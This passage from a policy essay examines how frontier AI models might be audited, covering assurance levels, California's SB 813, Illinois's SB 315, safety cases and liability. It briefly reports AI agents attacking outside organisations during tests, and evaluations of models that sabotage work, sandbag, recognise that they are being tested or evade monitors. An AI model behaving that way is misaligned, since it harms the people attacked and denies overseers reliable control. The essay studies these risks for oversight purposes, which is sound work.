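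To give an opinion against an outside standard, the hiring company's auditor could use EN 18286, the European standard on quality management. No comparable standard exists for the most advanced models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that no set of audit criteria for these models is universally accepted or detailed enough. An auditor could instead use a general management standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, but a company can have well-organized management procedures and still tolerate a lot of cyber risk.

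Auditors can judge a system safe only against a level of acceptable risk, and if they choose that level themselves, they are setting policy. They can reasonably make narrower statements, for example that in three weeks of testing through the public interface they found no evidence that the model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack. Shortening this to "auditors found the model safe" overstates the finding, which covers only that risk under those test conditions.

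### Four levels of assurance

Assurance is how confidently an independent party states that a claim meets given criteria. Accountants usually offer two degrees. With "limited" assurance, they state that they noticed nothing wrong, and with "reasonable" assurance, they state that the claim is right. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ mainly in how much the auditor can see and how much the auditor has to trust the company. They estimated the dates and costs in January 2026 and describe the costs as very uncertain.

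| Level | Duration | Access | Attainable | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Already | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Also samples of training and test logs, records of computing use and safety decisions, and interviews across the company | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
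| AAL-3, high | Several years | Also the inner workings of all models, the training data, and internal messages about safety | Possibly early 2027 | Several million a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Also tamper-evident logs and inspections at short notice | Possibly late 2027 | Several million a year |

The last two dates assume that somebody invests heavily and soon. The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. METR reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk that its models might sabotage work, and the paper counts that review among the first AAL-1 audits.

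At AAL-1, auditors largely take the company's word for how it works. They can detect a dangerous ability that standard tests reveal, but not a gap between the company's documents and its practice. They may also find that the flagship product is well controlled but miss a riskier model that only employees use, a problem Brundage and colleagues call "portfolio blindness." The attack on Hugging Face involved an unreleased OpenAI model, so an audit of the public GPT-5.6 Sol alone could have missed part of the danger.

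At AAL-2, auditors repeat a sample of the company's own evaluations and check that the model they tested is the one customers get. A sample can easily miss a few bad results. Suppose our provider ran 200 internal evaluations and misreported four, and the auditor repeats 20 of them at random. The chance of picking at least one of the four is

1 − (180 × 179 × 178 × 177) / (200 × 199 × 198 × 197) ≈ 0.35.

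To have a 95% chance, the auditor would have to repeat 105 of the 200. This is one reason the paper treats AAL-2 as able to find carelessness but not sophisticated fraud. AAL-3 should reveal most attempts at concealment. AAL-4 is meant for readers who assume the company would cheat if it could, and it borrows methods that states use to check compliance with arms control treaties.

A higher assurance level gives more confidence in the finding, but the finding is only as useful as the criteria it is based on. An AAL-4 audit could show almost beyond doubt that our provider stayed within its limit of eight break-ins, and that limit could still be far too high.

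The paper recommends that audits use criteria defined beforehand, so that readers can compare companies. It also recommends that auditors be free to choose their own metrics and decide what counts as success, because otherwise they would just confirm whatever test the company prefers. Both aims are sensible, but they conflict whenever two auditors choose differently. Publishing the audit plan before the audit starts, as the paper suggests, would stop an auditor from adjusting the criteria to fit the results, but two auditors could still choose different criteria.

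Brundage and colleagues also want findings to expire. Each finding would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and the safety settings, and would lapse or drop to a lower level when one of them changes materially. They acknowledge that nobody has agreed how large a change in a model's abilities should count as material.

### What SB 813 leaves to the auditor

California governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The law creates "independent verification organisations", auditors that the state designates as expert in assessing AI risks and choosing the metrics for doing so. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), sets 1 January 2028 as the deadline for the application requirements and the criteria for choosing organisations, so the first designations could come later. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) instead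 reported that date as the deadline for certifying the organisations.

Under SB 813, applicants must tell the Government Operations Agency which "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" they propose to use. When the agency writes its criteria for auditors, it must look at existing standards and consider each applicant's expertise, independence and handling of conflicts of interest. It does not have to decide how safe a model should be, so the bill leaves the criteria for models mostly to the auditors.

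The agency must regularly review its criteria and revise them as technology and best practice change. Auditors can also change their methods, and must report these changes once a year, starting no sooner than 12 months after the state designates them. An auditor that replaces its main benchmark a month after designation could therefore wait eleven months before reporting the change. A customer comparing two certificates from the same auditor would need to find out whether it used the same test for both.

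California came close to setting criteria for models. In June 2026 the bill still provided for a commission that would write two standards, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). A "minimum compliance standard" would have covered what state law requires, and an "advanced safety standard" systems that do substantially better. The commission would have reviewed both at least once a year and published the date of each revision, making it easier to tell which version an auditor had used.

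The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the expertise to judge standards for medicine, finance, transport and everything else. It also said the bill left unclear whether the standards were advisory or in practice mandatory. Both complaints have merit. But without the commission, the same difficult judgements fall to whichever organisations apply, and they don't answer to voters.

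No company has to hire a verification organisation, and the reward for doing so shrank as the bill changed. The 2025 version would have given a certified developer a presumption of reasonable care. Suppose a hospital sues our provider because hackers used its model to shut down the hospital's computers. The court would have assumed that the provider had been careful unless the hospital had evidence strong enough to overturn that assumption.

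By June 2026 the presumption was gone. Under the final law, an audit that follows a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a lawsuit. Our provider can show the court that it had an audit, and the court will weigh that with the other evidence. A court might well have admitted the audit without this provision. The provision also applies whatever the audit found, so the hospital can use an unfavourable report against the provider.

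It isn't clear which audits qualify. The agency has to identify existing standards when it writes its criteria, but applicants propose their own methods. The law does not specify whether designation turns those methods into standards "identified under this chapter", so a court may have to decide whether an audit that uses an organisation's own benchmark counts.

Giving an audit a weaker legal effect than a presumption seems right as long as good auditors can disagree about the same model. A presumption would have given legal weight to tests before anybody knew whether they measured the danger, and a developer could have earned it by hiring a lenient auditor. Developers can still fairly complain that they have less reason to pay for a voluntary audit that protects them so little.

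### Two auditors, one model

Suppose California designates two organisations, A and B, and both test our provider's model on the same fifty simulated networks. Both consider the risk acceptable if the model breaks into fewer than ten. A gives the model one attempt at each network, and the model breaks into seven. B gives it up to four attempts, because a real attacker would not give up after one. If every attempt has a 14% chance of success, independent of the others, B should expect

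50 × (1 − 0.86⁴) ≈ 23

break-ins. The true figure would probably be lower, because a network that resists one attempt is more likely to resist the next. But B needs only ten to reach the opposite finding from A.

The organisations could also reach different verdicts from the same test and the same score. Suppose A accepts any score under the limit of ten, while B requires 95% confidence that the true figure is under ten. If the model breaks into seven networks, it would pass under A's rule but fail under B's, because a score of seven is too high to give that confidence.

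Neither organisation has done anything wrong. B's four attempts are a better guide to misuse, while A's single attempt costs less when comparing many models. Both could have the expertise and independence required under SB 813 and could have described their methods accurately in their applications. But "verified by a designated organisation" is not a reliable criterion in ISAE 3000's sense, even though each method may be fairly reliable by itself.

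Because developers choose their auditors, they can hire several and show customers only the most favourable report. Suppose a model is unsafe and each auditor has a 20% chance of passing it by mistake, independently of the others. A developer that hires three auditors has a chance of 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, of getting at least one favourable report. SB 813 requires auditors to report on their methods every year, but it does not require developers to publish unfavourable findings.

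Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares this to the bond market before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could in effect shop for the rating they wanted (Jefferson Public Radio). The comparison is good, although bond sellers had a large market of investors who needed ratings, while developers in California can skip the audit.

There is also a case for letting auditors use different methods. If the state had picked A's test in 2028, people might not have noticed how much more the model can do in four attempts. When two competent auditors disagree, officials who see both reports learn which choices matter. The agency could get most of this benefit with fewer drawbacks by asking every organisation to run one common test alongside its own. Readers could then tell whether a difference comes from the model or from the auditor.

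### What other audits measure

California paired SB 813 with AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) analysed an early version that set minimum standards for audits "pursuant to any state statutes", so another law would have to supply the criteria for those audits.

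California does not yet require audits of advanced models. Legislators removed the audit requirement from SB 53 to address opposition, according to the California State Assembly, and several bills on chatbots and automated decisions also lost their audit requirements. Business groups argued that requiring audits made no sense while AI auditors had no agreed procedures and no body to discipline them. Setting up a registry before the first mandatory audit partly answers that objection, so California has some reason to do it in that order.

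Illinois went further in May 2026, when its legislature passed SB 315, a bill that requires large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The table compares what auditors would measure under each text, including the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that two members of Congress released in June 2026.

| Text | Who needs an audit | What the auditor compares the company with |
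|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Nobody | Methods the auditor proposed, and standards the state agency identifies |
| California AB 1405 | Companies that another state law requires to have one | That other law |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers, every year | SB 315 itself, including the duty to follow their own frameworks |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Large developers, twice a year | The Act, and whether the framework is adequate |

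An Illinois audit is mainly an opinion on procedure. The auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied", describe any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The audit should catch a company that ignores its own framework, and the assessment of controls may reveal that the safety staff have no real power. But the audit would not catch a company that faithfully follows a weak framework.

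SB 315 requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants know what that means for a balance sheet, but auditors will have to work out what it means for a cyber evaluation, and also decide what is "material". Suppose our provider released a model that broke into nine networks, noticed after three days that its limit was eight, and withdrew the model. One auditor might call that a minor lapse followed by a prompt correction, and another a breach of the most important rule in the framework.

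The lead auditor must sign the report and explain the method, so the reader will at least know whom to ask. Illinois's Attorney General and emergency management agency can see the whole report, while the public gets a high-level summary. Those officials could therefore compare how different auditors treat similar lapses, but customers mostly could not.

The federal draft requires more than Illinois does. To judge whether a framework is adequate, an auditor needs an outside standard. The draft would have a federal centre develop voluntary standards, but until it does, auditors would again have to rely on their own judgement.

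### Who lets the auditor in, and who pays

Developers began to accept outside auditors in September 2026 without waiting for these laws. After AI agents attacked several organisations during tests, the heads of leading companies committed to independent evaluations of their models. That month Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia also signed a voluntary accord with the Trump administration on internal oversight.

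The White House gave dates for this after a meeting with the six companies on 3 December. Its statement, quoted in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, commits the companies to hiring an external auditor by the end of December and to having "minimum internal standards for internal controls" by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore be hired a month before there are standards for them to check. If they helped to write the standards, they would be auditing their own work. Since the statement calls the standards internal, each company will presumably set its own.

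ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will study whether selected models, some of them unreleased, could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Depending on the task, evaluators may see source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the engineers responsible.

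This is much of the access that AAL-2 requires, and some of it goes further. But each evaluator has one part of the company to examine, and none is responsible for an opinion on the whole. Goodfire will help OpenAI's researchers debug models during training, and its work is mainly for them. That is useful, but it is closer to consulting than to assurance, and Brundage and colleagues want auditors to keep the two strictly separate.

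All of this access depends on the developer's goodwill. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Assembly member who wrote AB 1405, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators tell her they have to be careful because they want companies "to let us back in". Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs (CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). Neither gave an example of an evaluator changing a finding. The pressure would more likely affect which questions an evaluator asks, and outsiders could very rarely detect that.

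Under SB 813, a verification organisation may accept market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment may not depend on the result. An auditor that wants next year's contract still has a reason to please the company. In other industries, rules often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. AI evaluators would find it hard to stay below those limits. One that earned all its income in equal shares from the six companies that signed the accord would get about 17% from each.

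Even evaluators that take no fee may depend on a developer's resources. According to The Next Web, METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free. METR did the analysis with a model from the same family as those involved in the attack. That doesn't make its findings wrong, and they embarrassed OpenAI. But the model access alone was worth as much as a whole AAL-1 audit might cost, and few non-profits could have paid for it.

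Siegel-Singh wants companies and governments to pay into a common fund for evaluators, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea. Her organisation's *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit evaluators as well as fund them. Under the scheme by Brundage and colleagues, an audit can reach AAL-3 only if someone other than the developer pays for it, so a developer-funded audit under SB 813 could reach AAL-2 at most.

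Public funding can make evaluators independent of developers, but it doesn't by itself give them access to undisclosed information. New York has started a state-run testing programme with more than 80 scientists and no developer funding, but it can study only what companies disclose publicly (Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*). Its researchers will see less than OpenAI's invited evaluators do.

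More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September asking developers to admit several evaluation groups at once, give them the same access as the company's own safety staff, and leave them full editorial control. A company would gain less from excluding a critical evaluator if several others had access. Under Anthropic's somewhat similar proposal for a federal law, an evaluator would read the developer's unredacted risk report and publish a review of it, and could generally publish anything except confidential information.

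Requiring audits by law would give evaluators access that a company cannot easily withdraw. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong legal requirements would also prevent companies from running tests just for show. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, expects that once audits are a legal duty, companies will do the minimum and evaluators will find it harder to persuade them to make deeper changes. Both effects seem likely. O'Shaughnessy's worry matters most for companies that would have welcomed evaluators anyway, but legislators presumably care more about the ones that wouldn't.

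### What California's experts recommended

In September 2026 Newsom also ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws. The Government Operations Agency took advice from the state's emergency services office and four experts, Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich, and published the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in November. The report's main proposal on audits, as summarised in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), is that the state should set baseline standards and companies should undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.

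This would reverse two choices in SB 813 by making audits mandatory and having the state write the criteria. Licensed verification organisations would turn the state's standards into test procedures, get sufficient access to the models, and give regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The state could revoke the licence of an organisation that lost its independence or expertise. The report also recommends emergency powers to shut down a dangerous model, and a power to limit the use of AI to design more advanced AI.

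Organisations A and B could still disagree under this system. If the state standard required cyber risk to be "low", A could test for that with one attempt per network and B with four. To prevent this, the state would have to specify the number of attempts, the tools and the decision rule, and then revise them whenever the test became outdated.

The report also recommends that the state consider assigning auditors itself, according to CalMatters, which would do more to curb shopping for auditors. In the earlier example, a developer with an unsafe model had a 49% chance of getting at least one favourable report from three auditors. If the state picked one of the three at random, the chance would fall back to 20%. Assignment would also weaken the soft pressure that Saurous described, because an auditor's next job would no longer depend on pleasing the last client. But the state would need to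 know which auditors are competent to evaluate which models, and with only a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide, it may often have little choice.

The report also proposes a surcharge on the fees that companies pay auditors, to fund a public computing service. The surcharge would discourage voluntary audits, so it makes sense only if the state requires audits.

None of the recommendations binds anyone until legislators act. They could introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly when he takes office in January (Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026)). The agency still has to write its criteria for verification organisations under SB 813 without knowing whether a new law will soon replace the voluntary system those criteria are meant for.

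## Duties of process and argument in place of fixed results

Legislators can write an enforceable duty even if nobody can say how many break-ins make a model too dangerous. They can require a developer to follow a set procedure for managing the risk, or to explain convincingly why its model is safe before training or releasing it. Alternatively, they can set no duty in advance and make the developer pay for any harm it causes.

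### Regulating how a company plans

Scholars of regulation call the first approach management-based regulation. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes it as directing organisations to plan for a public goal while letting them choose how to reach it. The paper contrasts it with two more traditional kinds of rule, which the table applies to the provider in the cyber example.

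| Kind of rule | What the law fixes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Technology-based | The means | Disconnect every test machine from the internet |
| Performance-based | The result | Release no model that breaks into ten or more of fifty specified networks |
| Management-based | The planning | Work out how the model could help attackers, choose controls, check that they work, and correct them |

Coglianese and Lazer argue that management-based rules can be effective when risks vary a lot from firm to firm and results are hard to measure. A cannery and a fish market can both make people ill, but in different ways, so one technical rule would fit neither well. Results are hard to measure because nobody can test every tin, and each business knows its own work better than an inspector does.

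AI certainly meets the condition about measurement, but only partly meets the one about variety. High-risk systems under the EU's AI Act range from exam marking to medical devices, but the most advanced general-purpose models are more alike, and only a few companies build them. A regulator could get to know each company and write fairly specific rules. The case for process duties on these models therefore depends mostly on the tests being poor, and would weaken if the tests improved.

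The approach also requires a lot of work from the regulator. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that it intertwines the public and private sectors far more than other rules do, because regulators have to intervene at several stages of production and "good management" is ambiguous. An inspector would have to read our provider's plan, check that engineers follow it, and find out whether the plan works. Just collecting and filing the plans would take much less work, but the inspector would learn little about the model.

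There was little evidence that such rules reduced harm when scholars first studied them. Coglianese and Lazer relied on case studies from food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection. Case studies can show how a rule works in practice but rarely how much harm it prevented, since firms that plan well may have been careful already. Coglianese and Nash (2006) noted that researchers had done relatively few empirical studies of management-based strategies and had made surprisingly little effort to synthesise the results.

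A convincing study would compare similar firms with and without the duty over several years. This is possible for factories because there are many of them and only some states require planning. Massachusetts, for example, requires firms to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals. AI has too few developers and serious incidents for such a study. If ten developers had ten serious incidents between them in the year before a law and five in the year after, the drop of five would be only about 1.3 times the standard deviation expected from chance, √(10 + 5) ≈ 3.9. Legislators who choose process duties for advanced AI therefore rely mostly on analogy.

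### An "appropriate" level of accuracy

Article 15 of the AI Act reads like a performance duty, because it requires a high-risk system to "achieve an appropriate level of accuracy". Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, 2026) expect the supporting standards to work more like process rules. The draft European accuracy standard, prEN 18229-2, is supposed to explain how to select, measure and validate accuracy metrics and what to document. They expect it to leave the important choices to providers, and ultimately to the agencies that enforce the Act. EN 18286, the quality management standard they cite, is also mainly about procedure.

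The paper's example is an app that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, with a claimed "99.8% accuracy". Suppose 10,000 people use such an app and 20 of them have melanoma. The invented figures below compare an app that finds most of the cancers with one that labels everybody healthy.

| | Always answers "healthy" | Flags suspicious moles |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas found | 0 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Healthy people flagged by mistake | 0 | 500 |
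| Accuracy (share of all answers that are right) | 99.8% | 95.0% |
| Recall (share of melanomas found) | 0% | 90% |
| Precision (share of flagged people who have melanoma) | None flagged | 3.5% |

By accuracy in the statistical sense, the useless app wins. A provider could correct for this by deciding that one missed melanoma is as bad as U false alarms. The first app then scores 20 × U and the second 2 × U + 500, with lower scores being better, so the second app is better if

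U > 500 / 18 ≈ 28.

Medicine alone cannot determine the value of U, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues add that even assuming such a number exists is controversial, because it means weighing a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service.

The acceptable level also depends on how people use the app. The paper argues that if a hospital replaces yearly check-ups by dermatologists with the app, the app should perform better than dermatologists. If it only supplements visits to a general practitioner, a lower level may be enough. The provider also has to choose the test data. A provider that balances this data by sex and by ethnicity separately may still have very few black women in it, and could miss that the app works badly for them. If the data includes ten melanomas from that group and the app finds eight, its true recall for the group could plausibly be anywhere from about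 44% to 97%.

The Act requires the provider to document many of these choices. The technical documentation must list the metrics, explain why they suit the system, and give the accuracy for relevant groups of people. If a provider does not justify its metrics, an authority can penalise it without first working out the right value of U. But the provider must also comply with Article 15, so even if it documents everything, its level of accuracy may not be "appropriate".

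Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that uniform thresholds cannot work for high-risk systems because their uses differ so much. That seems right for the Act as a whole, but it is less convincing for a single use. The Commission already sets thresholds for tests that diagnose HIV, and could in principle set a minimum recall for melanoma apps. The researchers doubt that even standards for specific tasks will settle such questions, because standards bodies usually avoid hard value judgements and scientists don't agree on acceptable error rates.

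### Compliance on paper

The main objection to process duties is that a company can complete every step and still have an unsafe system. The provider of the useless melanoma app could write ten careful pages on why it chose accuracy as its metric. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues themselves fear that providers will fall back on superficial evaluations.

Events at OpenAI show that a company can follow a procedure without letting it affect a decision. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman report in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* that two employees e-mailed top executives months before the company's agents attacked other organisations. The employees warned that nobody was properly monitoring its newest models during testing, and the executives ignored them, according to the article. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on the issues people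 report. If the law had required only that staff be able to raise concerns, OpenAI would have complied, because these employees did raise them.

Supporters of process duties can answer that the duty was too weak. The law could require a senior manager to reply to each warning in writing and either act on it or explain why not. It could also require a company to stop a test when a result exceeds a limit the company has set. Even a procedure that fails leaves records that investigators can later use to prove managers knew about a danger. These measures work well against carelessness, but less well against a company that writes plausible reasons for whatever it already wanted to do. To reject those reasons, an inspector has to judge their substance, which requires some idea of what is safe enough.

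Legislators can also combine planning duties with a few fixed rules that are easy to check. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) states that the responsible approach at present is to train the most advanced models without live internet access. An inspector could verify compliance with such a rule without reading any plan. The rule might become unnecessary or inadequate, but applying it doesn't require measuring what the model can do.

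### A small safety case

A safety case goes further than a planning duty because the developer has to defend a conclusion. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used them long before AI developers did. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Unlike a test report, a safety case has to explain why a test score supports the conclusion.

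A real one could run to hundreds of pages, but our provider's might have this core. All the figures are invented.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Offering the model on our own servers, with its misuse filters on, will lead to fewer than five serious break-ins a year |
| Argument | The filters stop most attackers, and the model fails to help most of the others |
| Evidence | Testers posing as attackers got past the filters in 2% of attempts, and the model broke into 7 of 50 simulated networks |
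| Assumptions | Attackers make about 1,000 attempts a year, real networks are at least as hard as the simulated ones, nobody steals the model, and it did not underperform on purpose |
| Conditions that would invalidate it | A published trick for getting past the filters, a theft of the model, or a test in which it breaks into 13 or more of 50 networks |

The argument combines modest versions of two of the four categories that Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, discuss: that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe, and that the measures controlling it are strong enough. If 2% of 1,000 attempts get past the filters and 14% of those succeed, the provider should expect

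1,000 × 0.02 × 0.14 = 2.8

break-ins a year, which is under five.

Once the reasoning is written down, a reviewer can look for its weakest point. The weakest point here is probably the multiplication, which assumes that attackers who get past the filters are no better than average at using the model, when they are probably more skilled. If they succeed 40% of the time, the total rises to eight, and the claim is false even though every test result is correct.

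AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, defines a safety case as an argument about "a particular training or deployment context", so our provider would need a new case if it let people download the model. Users could then remove the filters, and 1,000 attempts would lead to about 140 break-ins.

A safety case can still apply when the test changes because its claim doesn't mention any particular test. When a university publishes more realistic networks in May, the provider runs its model on them and replaces the old evidence. Suppose the model breaks into 15 of 50. The expected number of break-ins rises to six a year, so the provider must improve its filters until no more than about 1.7% of attempts get through, or stop offering the model. If the law had specified the original 50 networks, the model would still pass with its score of seven until legislators amended the law.

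Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, see safety cases as a way to carry out the plans in companies' safety frameworks. A framework states in general terms what a company will do about cyber risk, for example, and a safety case applies that to one model and one release.

### Moving the burden of proof

Under most of the duties described so far, an authority that doubts a model's safety has to prove something against the developer. A law that forbids release until a reviewer accepts the safety case shifts the burden of proof to the developer, who has to wait if the evidence is unclear.

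The lack of an accepted test for long-range autonomy helped OpenAI in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, but it would have counted against the company if OpenAI had been required to make a safety case. OpenAI sometimes accepts this burden voluntarily. In August 2026 it wrote that its Astra models "may have" a critical level of cyber capability, and that it was keeping many of its workloads paused until it had moved them to more secure systems.

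Reversing the burden of proof also delays models that are in fact safe. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, probably met the invented 16-hour limit by METR's usual way of counting, but OpenAI could not have shown this with 95% confidence. Whether that is too strict depends on how bad a mistake would be. A delay of a few months seems reasonable for a model that might help somebody shut down hospitals, but not for one that writes slightly better marketing copy.

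The burden of proof moves to the developer only if somebody outside the company can refuse to let it release the model. A law that only requires a developer to write a safety case and keep it on file imposes a process duty, and an authority that disagrees with the argument still has to prove that it is inadequate. The Model Report under the EU's code is much like a safety case, but it doesn't move the burden, because the provider itself decides whether to release the model.

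### OpenAI's safety cases for training

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which gives guidelines for using safety cases earlier, while a model is still in training. OpenAI says structured safety documentation "should be required" before a developer continues any advanced reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI concedes that it will be hard to make safety cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

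The documentation covers three technical defences. The first is to avoid rewarding bad behaviour, for example by cleaning up the training tasks and penalising models that exploit faults in them. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should also track how often a model recognises that it is in a test, and set thresholds at which development cannot proceed. The second is containment, which includes letting versions of the model try to break out under controlled conditions so that engineers can close the gaps. The third is live monitoring, with a system that pauses a run if nobody responds to an urgent alert in time.

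*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on a Chinese financial news site, describes how OpenAI would review the case. Someone other than the case's author looks for flaws in the argument, independently estimates the risk, and presents both in a "dissent report", to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check whether the argument is valid. If a discovery such as a new security flaw might invalidate the case, a plan to pause every affected run takes effect immediately.

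This procedure is more demanding than SB 53 requires, but everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not the use or release of the finished model. In November OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. It acknowledged that these requirements slow its releases. If OpenAI wrote the procedure into the framework it uses for SB 53, California could penalise it for skipping a step.

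OpenAI wants the outside evaluators it admitted in November to complement its safety cases. The evaluator Apollo Research will assess four claims, which thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a blog post, quotes:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

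These claims depend on each other. The third gives little support without the fourth, because a record with no attempts at subversion is good evidence only if monitors would have noticed an attempt. The second depends on how hard the testers tried and whether the model had detected that it was being tested.

Apollo will put six people on the work for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions limit what readers can conclude. It cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Readers will therefore get Apollo's verdict on each claim but may not be able to check all the reasoning. This is a significant loss because a safety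 case is meant to let people examine the argument.

### A persuasive case for an unsafe model

People who set out to argue that something is safe tend to find reasons why it is. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases?* warns that describing the task as "building an argument for safety" could encourage motivated reasoning rather than objective assessment. OpenAI's dissent report is a sensible remedy, but a colleague of the person who wrote the safety argument may hesitate to block a run on which the company has spent a great deal. An outsider with the same access and no stake in the launch date would probably find more problems.

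Writing the case can also correct the author's thinking. The same article quotes Joshua Clymer, who expects most of the value of safety cases to come from researchers thinking more clearly. His example is failures that are too rare to appear in evaluations but common enough to occur in use. If a model passes all 3,000 tests, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about one in 1,000. At a million uses a day, that still allows up to 1,000 failures a day. Someone who has to explain in writing why the tests are enough will notice this and have to add another defence, such as monitoring.

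Reviewers also lack a benchmark for when a safety case is good enough. Suppose a case depends on five independent assumptions. A reviewer who thinks each is 95% likely to be true will put the chance that all five hold at 77%, while one who thinks each is 90% likely will put it at 59%. Neither has made a mistake, and there is no rule for deciding whether 77% would be enough. Feakins and colleagues find significant limitations in the safety cases that AI alignment researchers have developed so far.

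OpenAI has proposed a wider version of the idea without solving this problem. It wants developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability limits. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, the proposal leaves open where the limits are and how to pass the check. A legislature could at least set the claim that a case has to prove, such as a maximum yearly probability of a catastrophe. Reviewers would still disagree about whether a case proves it, but they would be judging every case against the same claim.

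Safety cases can also turn into paperwork, even in industries with long experience of them. The Nimrod Review found in 2009 that an aircraft's safety case had become a paper exercise. Critics make the same objection to process duties, and a longer document does not answer it. It helps more if the case lists events that would invalidate it and somebody is assigned to watch for them, because a run or a release can then be stopped even after everybody has signed the case. Reviewers could also test whether a case is more than paperwork by picking an assumption at random and asking the engineers what they would do tomorrow if it proved false.

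### Paying for harm afterwards

Legislators who doubt that anyone can judge safety in advance may prefer liability, which makes a developer compensate the people it harms. Under liability, nobody has to write a standard or review an argument. The developer knows its model best and can choose the precautions that cost less than the harm they prevent. If the developer finds a better test next year, it has a reason to start using that test immediately.

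This works best for harms that are fairly common and not too large. For a rare catastrophe, the trouble is that a company cannot pay more than it has. Let Δp be the amount by which a precaution reduces the probability of a disaster, H the harm, A the most the company can pay, and c the cost of the precaution. The precaution is worth taking for society if Δp × H > c, but the company saves money only if

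Δp × min(H, A) > c.

Suppose a safeguard costs €100 million and reduces the yearly chance of a €500 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. It prevents €500 million of expected harm, so society should want it. But a company worth €50 billion can't pay more than that in compensation, so the safeguard would save it only €50 million in expected payments, and it has a financial reason to leave the safeguard out. If victims could prove their case only half the time, the saving would fall to €25 million.

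Compulsory insurance would make more money available to victims, and insurers might require good safeguards before selling a policy. But insurers would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened, using the same tests that regulators find unreliable, and they would cap their payouts. Compensation is also a poor remedy for mass deaths.

Companies also learn slowly from rare disasters. A developer that omits the safeguard in the example could easily go decades without a lawsuit, and its managers may take that as proof that they were right to omit it. Managers who expect to leave within five years have even less reason to worry.

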